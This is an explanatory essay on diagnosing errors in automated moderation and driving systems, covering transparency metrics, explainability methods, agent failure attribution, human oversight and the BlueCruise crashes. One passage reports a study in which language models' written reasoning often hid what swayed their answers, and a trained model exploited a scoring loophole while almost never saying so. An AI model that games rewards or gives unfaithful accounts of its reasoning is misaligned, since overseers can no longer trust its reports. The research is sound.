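TikTok removes about 0.5 per cent of uploads worldwide, so a test set in which 96 per cent of items broke the rules can't have been a random sample of uploads. It may have consisted largely of videos that the system had already picked out, in which case the recall figure leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's test set, judging by its figures, was much closer to a sample of everything that people post. The two accuracy scores therefore aren't comparable, and Facebook's higher score doesn't mean that its software is better; by the company's own figures, the software misses nearly half of violations.

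This assumes that a platform calculated its precision, recall and accuracy from the same items. Snapchat can't have done so, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.89, but it reported 0.84. It may have averaged results from different countries or tools. The release dates in Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) show that Snap, which owns Snapchat, issued a second version of the report in April, so the answer could depend on which version a researcher uses.

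YouTube's recall for user content is the strangest number in the table. Taken literally, it means the software catches three violations in every 2,000. YouTube may have counted a violation as missed unless software removed it without human involvement, but this is speculation. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the contrast with YouTube's near-perfect recall for advertisements raises questions about what the numbers mean. The software still scored 98.9 per cent for accuracy despite catching almost nothing, which again shows how little that measure reveals.

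Comparing a platform's figures over time is also risky. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025, before the common reporting format took effect. Six months later the figure was 91.8 per cent. TikTok's moderation may have become worse, but the earlier "accuracy" may also have meant something closer to precision, which was 97.6 per cent in the new report. Social Media Today quoted TikTok describing the precision figure as the share of automated decisions "confirmed as correct".

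Agarwal and colleagues explain that the law allows this because it doesn't define accuracy. A platform may base the figure on a fresh review of sampled posts or on the share of removals that nobody successfully appealed. The second method takes almost no extra work, and a platform can improve its score by rejecting more appeals. The template requires platforms to disclose their method, so a careful reader can notice the difference, but it doesn't require them to set a target beforehand against which to judge the result.

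Readers can still compare a platform's figures with each other. TikTok's precision of 97.6 per cent for automated decisions in the EU over six months means that 2.4 per cent of those removals were wrong. TikTok also reinstated 4.8 per cent of all the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. If both figures covered the same removals, and the reinstatements were admissions of error, precision could not have been above 95.2 per cent. TikTok could resolve the difference by publishing both figures for the same set of decisions.

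Maynard, who has combined the reports of 30 services, describes them in *VLOP dashboard* as the most comparable set so far, with important caveats. That description fits the format, which lets researchers load the files side by side and find contradictions much faster than before. But the format doesn't make the accuracy figures comparable, so ranking platforms by any of the three columns would be meaningless.

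The figures by language are weaker still. The largest platforms must break their accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. An average for Germany would hide how the software treats posts written there in Turkish or Arabic. Turkish, Arabic and Kiswahili are not official EU languages, so a platform could follow the rule exactly and still publish nothing about the languages in which people most suspect its software of failing.

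## What explanations of a learned model can and cannot show

Even an accurate error rate doesn't explain any particular mistake. A platform's records can show that its classifier gave a lawful post a score of 0.93, and a car's logs can show that its detector left a pedestrian off the list of objects, but neither shows why the model produced that output. Researchers have developed many post-hoc explanation methods, which try to recover part of the reason afterwards. These methods help with some kinds of error diagnosis, but several popular ones have failed simple tests, and people often can't use them to find a fault they don't already suspect.

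### How the main methods work

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The simplest kind takes an image x and the score S(x) that the model gave it, and computes the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, so that S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂) and describes the model completely. For a neural network, it describes only what happens very close to one image.

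A network that is already almost certain may hardly react to a small change, even in the pixels that made it certain. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a blank baseline image, x̄, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real one:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Two other common methods are SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM, which uses a late layer of the network and gives a coarser map.

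When the detector misses a pedestrian, the engineer also has to decide which score to explain, since there is no reported detection. One option is the "pedestrian" score that the network gave to that patch of road before the software discarded the score as too low.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In moderation, the players are the words of a post and the winnings are its score. The software scores the post with different words missing, then gives each word its average effect over every order in which the words could be added. If the post has n words and v(S) is the score when the model sees only the set of words S, the share of word i is

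φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out word i.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a toxicity classifier scores a two-word post as follows.

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 |
| "you" | 0.05 |
| "idiot" | 0.63 |
| "you idiot" | 0.93 |

Adding "you" raises the score by 0.02 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.16. Adding "idiot" raises the score by 0.60 if it is added first and by 0.88 if it is added second, so its share is 0.74. The shares add up to 0.90, the difference between the score for the full post and the score for no words.

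The result depends on what the software puts in place of a missing word. If it fills the gap with a neutral word instead of leaving it empty, "idiot" might score 0.87 without "you". The share for "you" would then be 0.04 and the share for "idiot" 0.86, although the model and post are the same. The calculation also grows quickly with the length of the post, since a 30-word post has more than a billion sets of words. SHAP, the best-known software for this, therefore approximates the values.

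A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would flip the result. If the platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more, the software searches for a new post x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to S(x′) < 0.90,

where d measures the size of the change, for instance in words. In the example, deleting either word is enough. The counterfactual search treats the two deletions as equally good, although the Shapley value of "idiot" is more than four times that of "you". For images, the smallest change is often a faint pattern that no person would notice, so engineers have to limit the search to changes that make sense, such as removing a bicycle from the scene.

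Investigators can also apply counterfactuals to a whole series of driving decisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of agency and intention for analysing an automated system after it has caused harm. Both measures use the highest and lowest chances of a collision that any way of driving could have produced. The car's agency is the difference between the two. Its "intention quotient" is the chance its actual driving produced, minus the lowest possible chance, divided by its agency. If the chance could have been anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent and the car's driving made it 25 per cent, its agency was 0.80 and its quotient was 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Despite its name, the quotient describes behaviour and implies no state of mind. It also depends on the investigator's model of how pedestrians move.

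Training-data attribution looks for the training examples behind a mistake. Its usual form, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on a test case x* would change if a training example z had counted for slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇L(x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example, and H describes how the total loss curves as the model's weights change. The output is a ranking of training examples. A moderation engineer could check the highest-ranked ones for harmless phrases that annotators labelled as threats.

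A probe tests whether a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce for an input, contain particular information. To test for pedestrians, an engineer records the activations for many images with and without a pedestrian, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from those numbers alone. If the probe finds a pedestrian that the detector missed, the information was present at that layer and the later layers lost it or didn't use it. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. To test that, the engineer has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. A related method called TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples.

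Language models can also write out reasons for a decision, and some driving models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, produce written reasoning along with a planned path. These are the easiest explanations to read, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may not describe what produced the decision.

Nearly all of these methods explain one model at a time. Omeiza and colleagues point out that only a few studies try to explain a whole system with interacting parts, such as a car.

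### Testing whether saliency maps depend on the model

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. A saliency map can look right without being faithful, because people tend to be satisfied when it highlights the object they can see.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether saliency maps explain what a network has learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and compares the maps before and after. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the original network learned. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network to memorise them. The new network matches the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of its training images but does no better than chance on other images.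 If its maps resemble the original network's, the maps can't explain how images relate to their true labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, because their maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did a method that combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

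After the top layers were randomized, the integrated gradients map no longer matched the original in which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. But the bird's shape was still visible in the map, so someone judging by eye could have accepted it even though the network had lost what it had learned.

Later work has questioned how much the tests establish about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. The warning against judging maps by eye has held up better. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that in the 2018 results, some numerical measures distinguished maps that looked very similar.

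*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to object detectors, the kind of model that can fail to detect a pedestrian. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because it shows that a saliency map depends on the model, and an engineer also needs the map to help locate the fault.

### Whether explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects

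The explanation method LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. This example is often cited in support of explanation methods, but the researchers who demonstrated it already knew about the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for.

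Researchers trained image models with deliberate faults. In one task, estimating a child's age from a hand X-ray, they added a hospital tag to every image in one age group, so the model learned to recognise the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers classed a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed the model's prediction to the linked category more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

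When the researchers knew about a visible cue, such as the tag, and tested images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted it. However, the maps also highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On dog photographs, maps for the faulty models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, and maps for the sound models scored 0.73 to 0.81. An engineer could hardly have used these maps to tell which model was faulty. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

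The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
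| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

When people had no warning, explanations made them more doubtful about the faulty model, but their typical answer was still neutral. Those who saw influential training images were as doubtful about the sound model as about the faulty one. Only people who received both a warning and TCAV explanations tended to reject the faulty model.

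*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues. Even so, the results suggest that engineers should begin with a list of suspected cues and test each one. For a moderation classifier, the list might include group names, dialect words and quotation marks.

More recent research on people has focused on what they want from an explanation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary decisions made with AI advice. Participants described 60 actions they might take, such as phoning a pharmacist or asking for an audit, and 12 kinds of information they would rely on. When asked what they would do if they could see the variables the model used, one doctor said "I would trust the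 application more", which could be dangerous if the model is wrong. The interviews couldn't show whether any of the information would help someone find a fault, because participants worked from a mock screen with no real model behind it.

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 30 people received an explanation of an Austrian system for predicting jobseekers' chances of employment. The explanation covered the whole decision process, including the official who confirms or corrects each prediction. Participants could then discuss whether the system was fair, though in varying depth. This kind of explanation might help a banned user see that a reviewer could have stopped the ban, which a saliency map or a list of word scores would not show.

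### Whether a model's written reasons are true

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent.

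The researchers also trained a model on tasks whose scoring had a loophole. It learned to exploit the loophole almost every time, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time in most of the tasks.

These models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones. The rates also depend on the type of hint. Later in 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that a model could exploit only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Written reasons may therefore be better evidence when a model couldn't have reached its answer without writing them. A moderation model can probably recognise an insult without any written steps, so its stated reason for removing one deserves less trust.

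An engineer can check a model's written reason for a decision by changing what the reason refers to. If the written reason for removing a post is a threat in its last sentence, the engineer can delete that sentence and run the moderation model again. If the model still removes the post, something else was enough to cause the removal. Similarly, if a driving model's written reason for slowing is a pedestrian, the engineer can take the pedestrian out of a simulation and check whether the car still slows.

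### Finding the faulty step in another system's log

A company could also give a language model the log of a failure and ask where things went wrong, which researchers call automated failure attribution. They have tested it mainly on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often working together. These agents search the web or write code, so the results don't transfer directly to cars or moderation systems. But the problem is similar, since in each case an investigator has a long record in which many parts acted in turn.

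In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures in a dataset called Who&When. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

The researchers then tried three ways of questioning a language model: showing it the whole log, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2 per cent. On the shorter logs, a model shown the whole log did worse than random guessing at finding the step. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

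The methods did better on the failures as a group than on individual failures. On logs from one system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could use that result to decide which part of its system to improve first, but not to explain to a particular user what went wrong.

Newer results are better but still poor. According to *DeFA* (2026), three recent models that judged one step at a time found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of the same failures, and came within three steps in about 60 per cent. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the responsible agent in about 60 per cent of the harder cases but found the step with the error in only 7 per cent.

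Errors are hard to diagnose partly because logs are incomplete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures can't be diagnosed reliably from the logs, which record what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. The researchers collected 220 new failures with complete records. An automated judge found the faulty step 30 per cent of the time with the complete records, and 17 per cent of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised the figure only from 30 to 33 per cent. These results support logging what each stage of a driving or moderation system receives as well as what it produces.

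Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. If a later part of the system had the job of catching a mistake, they blame the step where it failed to do so. In Discord's mistaken bans, the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition was the false match, because without it there would have been no ban, while under Chen and colleagues' definition it was the bug that kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on which definition its examiners chose.

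Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by simulated customer service agents and could verify a decisive step in only 11 per cent. In most of the others, the agent gave up before finishing the task. Their labels put the fault at the point where it gave up, so a rule that always picked the last step, whatever the record contained, matched those labels 67 to 96 per cent of the time. Other failures have several errors. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent records in which people marked 841 errors, nearly six per record.

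Researchers have created failures on purpose so that the cause of each one is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes how they built Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 set, by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only the 12,326 that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models already find the error almost every time when only one agent is involved.

However, high scores on such a set may not indicate skill at diagnosis. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these failures, all from one agent that plays text games. A simple word-counting classifier picked the faulty step every time, although it read each step without the rest of the run. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were right 56 to 59 per cent of the time. The logs were also flawed, because inserting the errors had cut off the agent's written reasoning after the faulty step.

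Xu and Gao then trained smaller language models on the labels, and these scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, much as the wolf classifier had relied on snow. A company that trained a diagnostic model on artificial crashes or staged moderation errors would run the same risk.

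An agent's activations may be more useful than a language model's opinion for detecting failures. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activations were from those in successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79 per cent of the time. A language model that judged the written record did so 43 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and called almost every run a failure. They tested only one judge with one set of instructions. The activation measure's rate fell to 62 per cent on failures where no tool returned an error message, so they recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

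### The case for models that people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow directly. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't agree with the model in every case, because then it could replace the model. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user doesn't know which those are. She also objected that saliency maps show which part of an image matters but not how the model uses that part. In her example, a picture of a dog produces similar maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

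Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In her best-known example, her group found three rules that predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts use. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check the facts the rules use and argue about whether the rules are fair.

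The main objection to this evidence is that it comes from tables in which each entry has a meaning of its own. A single pixel has no such meaning, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians in camera images. A list of banned words is interpretable, but it would remove a journalist's post for quoting a threat. If an interpretable detector misses more pedestrians, choosing it for its better explanations would lead to more deaths.

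In response, Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and it reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a similar approach with HiT, an image model designed so that people can trace its output to separate patches of the picture. Its saliency maps changed substantially when the researchers randomized its weights, as they should. With these designs, a person can see which patches the model relied on, but not why it treats two patches as alike.

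Rudin's case for interpretable models is stronger when applied to the parts of a system that surround a neural network. Uber's rule for discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions and its one-second delay before braking were ordinary instructions, so the company could describe exactly what they did. Waymo could likewise describe its school bus remedy as a change in priorities. An automated driving system could combine an opaque detector with a planner whose rules people can read, and a platform can make its thresholds and penalties readable too. Readable rules make faults easier to find once someone looks, but Uber still put cars on the road with faulty ones.

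### Choosing a method for the question

| Diagnostic question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which words or pixels raised this score? | Shapley values or integrated gradients | The answer changes with the baseline |
| Would the result have been different without this word or object? | Edit the input and run the model again | An unnatural edit can cause an error of its own |
| Does the model rely on a cue that engineers suspect? | The same edit on many examples, or TCAV | Misses cues that nobody suspects |
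| Did bad labels teach the model this mistake? | Training-data attribution, then retraining with corrected labels | The ranking is only an estimate |
| Did the detector have the information and lose it? | Probes at several layers | Information can be present but unused |
| Where should someone start reading a long log? | A language model's suggestion | Often names the wrong step |
| Did the system apply its own rule correctly? | Read the rule and the records | Works only for parts that people wrote |

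Suppose a classifier gives 0.93 to a post in which a journalist quotes a threat. Shapley values will probably show that the threatening words raised the score, but they would show the same for a real threat. A better test is to score the same threat with and without "he told police that" in front of it. If the score stays the same, the model does not distinguish the quoted threat from a real one. Engineers can repeat this with a few hundred quoted threats to see whether the problem is general, then use training-data attribution to check whether annotators had labelled quoted threats as violations. If they had, the engineers can correct the labels, retrain the model and run the same pairs of sentences again.

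## What human supervisors and reviewers can catch

An engineer can take a day to run those pairs of sentences, but the people who supervise these systems in use have to judge an output while there is still time to act on it, and most of them see no explanation of it. Companies and regulators still rely on them to catch the software's errors. How much they catch depends on what they can see, how long they have and whether their decision changes anything. The term "human oversight" covers four jobs that differ in all of these respects.

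| Job | What the person sees | Time to act | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using driver assistance | The road, and a display of which mode is on | Seconds, often without warning | Can brake or steer at any time |
| Test operator in a development car | The road, and the system's status | Seconds, at any point in a long shift | Can brake or steer at any time |
| Remote assistant | Pictures from the car, and its question | Often longer, if the car can wait | Gives advice, which the car may reject |
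| Content reviewer | The post, the rule and some context | Seconds to minutes, depending on the employer's targets | Decides only the posts that reach them |

Drivers and test operators have to notice errors themselves. Remote assistants and reviewers mostly start work when software sends them something, so they may never see the errors it makes with high confidence. Clyde (2021) points out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that moderation software selects which posts to flag, and which of those to remove automatically, before a reviewer sees anything.

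Clyde also argues that a platform with enough reviewers to judge every case properly would not need the software, but overlooks how much sorting the software does. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged fewer than two million of a billion posts. A workforce that could never read all billion might manage to review the flagged ones.

### When the human is a rubber stamp

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) calls a system quasi-automated if it includes a person who does little more than approve the machine's decisions.

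Wagner cites studies from 2014 to 2017 in which drivers took about 10 seconds to regain basic control from automation and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. In an emergency that allows less time, the main function of the driver of a partly self-driving car is to reassure the public and to be liable afterwards. But these times are for people who have stopped driving, and a driver who is still watching the road can brake within a second or two.

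His second example is a border search. Software scores airline passengers using their booking records and social media data, and a police officer searches the people it flags. In theory the officer can ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely in practice, partly because the police use each search to test whether the software is working. He bases this view on conversations with people who know the field, which are weaker evidence than a count of ignored flags. The officer is personally liable for a wrongful search, while the software's developers are not.

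The third case is Facebook's outsourced reviewers, who at the time had a few seconds for each item and received little pay or training. Software chose what they saw, and other software checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook kept them partly to give the impression that people were in charge. He doesn't prove this motive, and he accepts that the reviewers may also have done work that software could not.

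Wagner proposes seven criteria for distinguishing real human agency from nominal agency. The person needs enough time, suitable qualifications, support for stressful work, all the relevant information, and authority to change the result, which they should use regularly. The system should adapt to the person more than the reverse. The last criterion is liability. The more liability a company places on the person, the more likely it is that the person is there to absorb it.

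The criterion that reviewers regularly use their authority to overrule the software can mislead. If a classifier is right on 98 per cent of the posts it flags, a careful reviewer should overrule it only once in 50 posts, and will look much like someone who approves everything in the records. A platform can tell the two apart by adding deliberately mislabelled posts to the review queue. Airports similarly test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Deliberately introducing errors to test a driver on a motorway would be unsafe.

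Adding a nominal human reviewer can also change which law applies. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that adds a reviewer can claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated, and so avoid the safeguards. As Wagner acknowledges, European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice further limited this way of avoiding the rule, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice. It is still hard to prove that a review is nominal, because an outsider can seldom see how long a reviewer spent on a case or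 how often reviewers disagree with the software.

### Why people stop checking

Even a person with real authority may not use it, because of automation bias or loss of vigilance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to do nothing because it has raised no alarm, despite available evidence to the contrary. It can affect even a reviewer who reads every post closely. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention that occurs when someone watches for an event that rarely happens. It is mainly a problem for drivers and test operators, including the Uber operator in Tempe.

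In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automated monitor checked the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about 82 per cent of the missed faults when the monitor's reliability alternated between high and low, but only about 33 per cent when it stayed constant, because constant reliability gave them less reason to keep checking the gauges themselves.

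People miss more hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB's report on two crashes involving Ford cars, described below, cites an experiment in which people watched short clips of driving and looked for hazards. When only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious ones.

Content reviewers start with an advantage here because they see mistakes constantly. In the billion-post example, about half of the flagged posts were acceptable. But this advantage shrinks as the classifier improves. Once 98 per cent of flags are right, wrongly flagged posts are rare, and reviewers may become worse at spotting them just as the platform has more reason to trust the whole system.

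### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways but requires them to watch the road. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved.

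NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the San Antonio driver had enough time to react. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. He had been using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each.

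Ford's driver monitoring camera rated him attentive throughout those five seconds. It issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen, but a picture from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB had someone hold a phone there in another Mach-E and look at it, the system classified the gaze as on the road.

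Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter rules. It gives top marks only to systems that warn drivers after a three-second look away, and also when shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds in any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count, so none of the San Antonio Ford driver's last three glances would have reset it. It is less certain that another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, because the camera had already warned the Ford driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to the screen.

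The NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, and traced both failures partly to overreliance on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, and perhaps further by cannabis, and had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that the car's systems contributed to the San Antonio crash by not detecting and responding to the Honda. It also found that Ford contributed to the Philadelphia crash by letting BlueCruise run without the feature that holds a car near the speed limit.

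Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars is designed not to slow for a vehicle that it has never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Emergency braking is a separate system and may still act, though Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the system to brake in conditions like these. The owner's manual warns in general terms that the driver must watch the road, but doesn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system as a factor in either crash. That seems right about the drivers' general duties, but a driver could hardly be expected to know about a limit that the manual leaves out.

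The investigators also struggled to establish what the cars had done. US rules don't require a car to record whether driver assistance was on. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the BlueCruise data and camera images saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have told that BlueCruise was on in either car. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the second when the NTSB called.

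This also distorts the national figures. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars send automatically, so the gap partly reflects how much each company knows about its cars' crashes. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require both the recording and the automatic notification. It had first asked for recording rules in 2017, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to work on them.

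Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Apart from the missing recording, this is compatible with the NTSB's findings, because the NTSB mostly criticized a system that worked as Ford had designed it. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. According to Shepardson, who covered the hearing for Reuters, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise open at the time.

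Remedies include better monitoring and giving the driver more to do. The NTSB cites research in which cars that shared the steering with the driver kept to the centre of the lane less precisely, but their drivers paid more attention. As in the 1993 experiment, people supervised a machine better when it was visibly imperfect. This benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel, so it does not extend to BlueCruise, whose main selling point is hands-free driving.

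### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments mostly find that showing people the reasons for a system's outputs, so that they can spot the wrong ones, helps less than hoped and sometimes does harm.

In a series of experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with advice from a model. Those shown a simple model with all its workings visible were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from software. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept the software's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

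Faulty advice from a model can mislead professionals too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, sometimes with a model's advice. Without advice, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered that by 11.3 percentage points. When a heat map also showed what the biased model had relied on, often something irrelevant to the diagnosis, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for those who got sound advice.

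Explanations help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to see. People skipped the check when it took as much effort as solving the maze. A highlighted phrase may help a content reviewer, because reading the sentence around it takes a moment, but a list of 30 word scores probably would not.

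Changing the order of work can also help reviewers catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made 199 people think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the software's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people liked them least. A company that chose tools by its reviewers' preferences could therefore end up with those that help them catch the fewest mistakes.

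The widest summary is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations from the AI made no reliable difference. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

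That pattern is probably the most useful result for deciding where to put a reviewer. A person who can tell that a journalist is quoting a threat should improve on a classifier that can't, but may make things worse by second-guessing the software about whether two images are copies. Most of the experiments are short, and few involve people who do the task all day, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a moderation centre.

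### What is known about remote assistants

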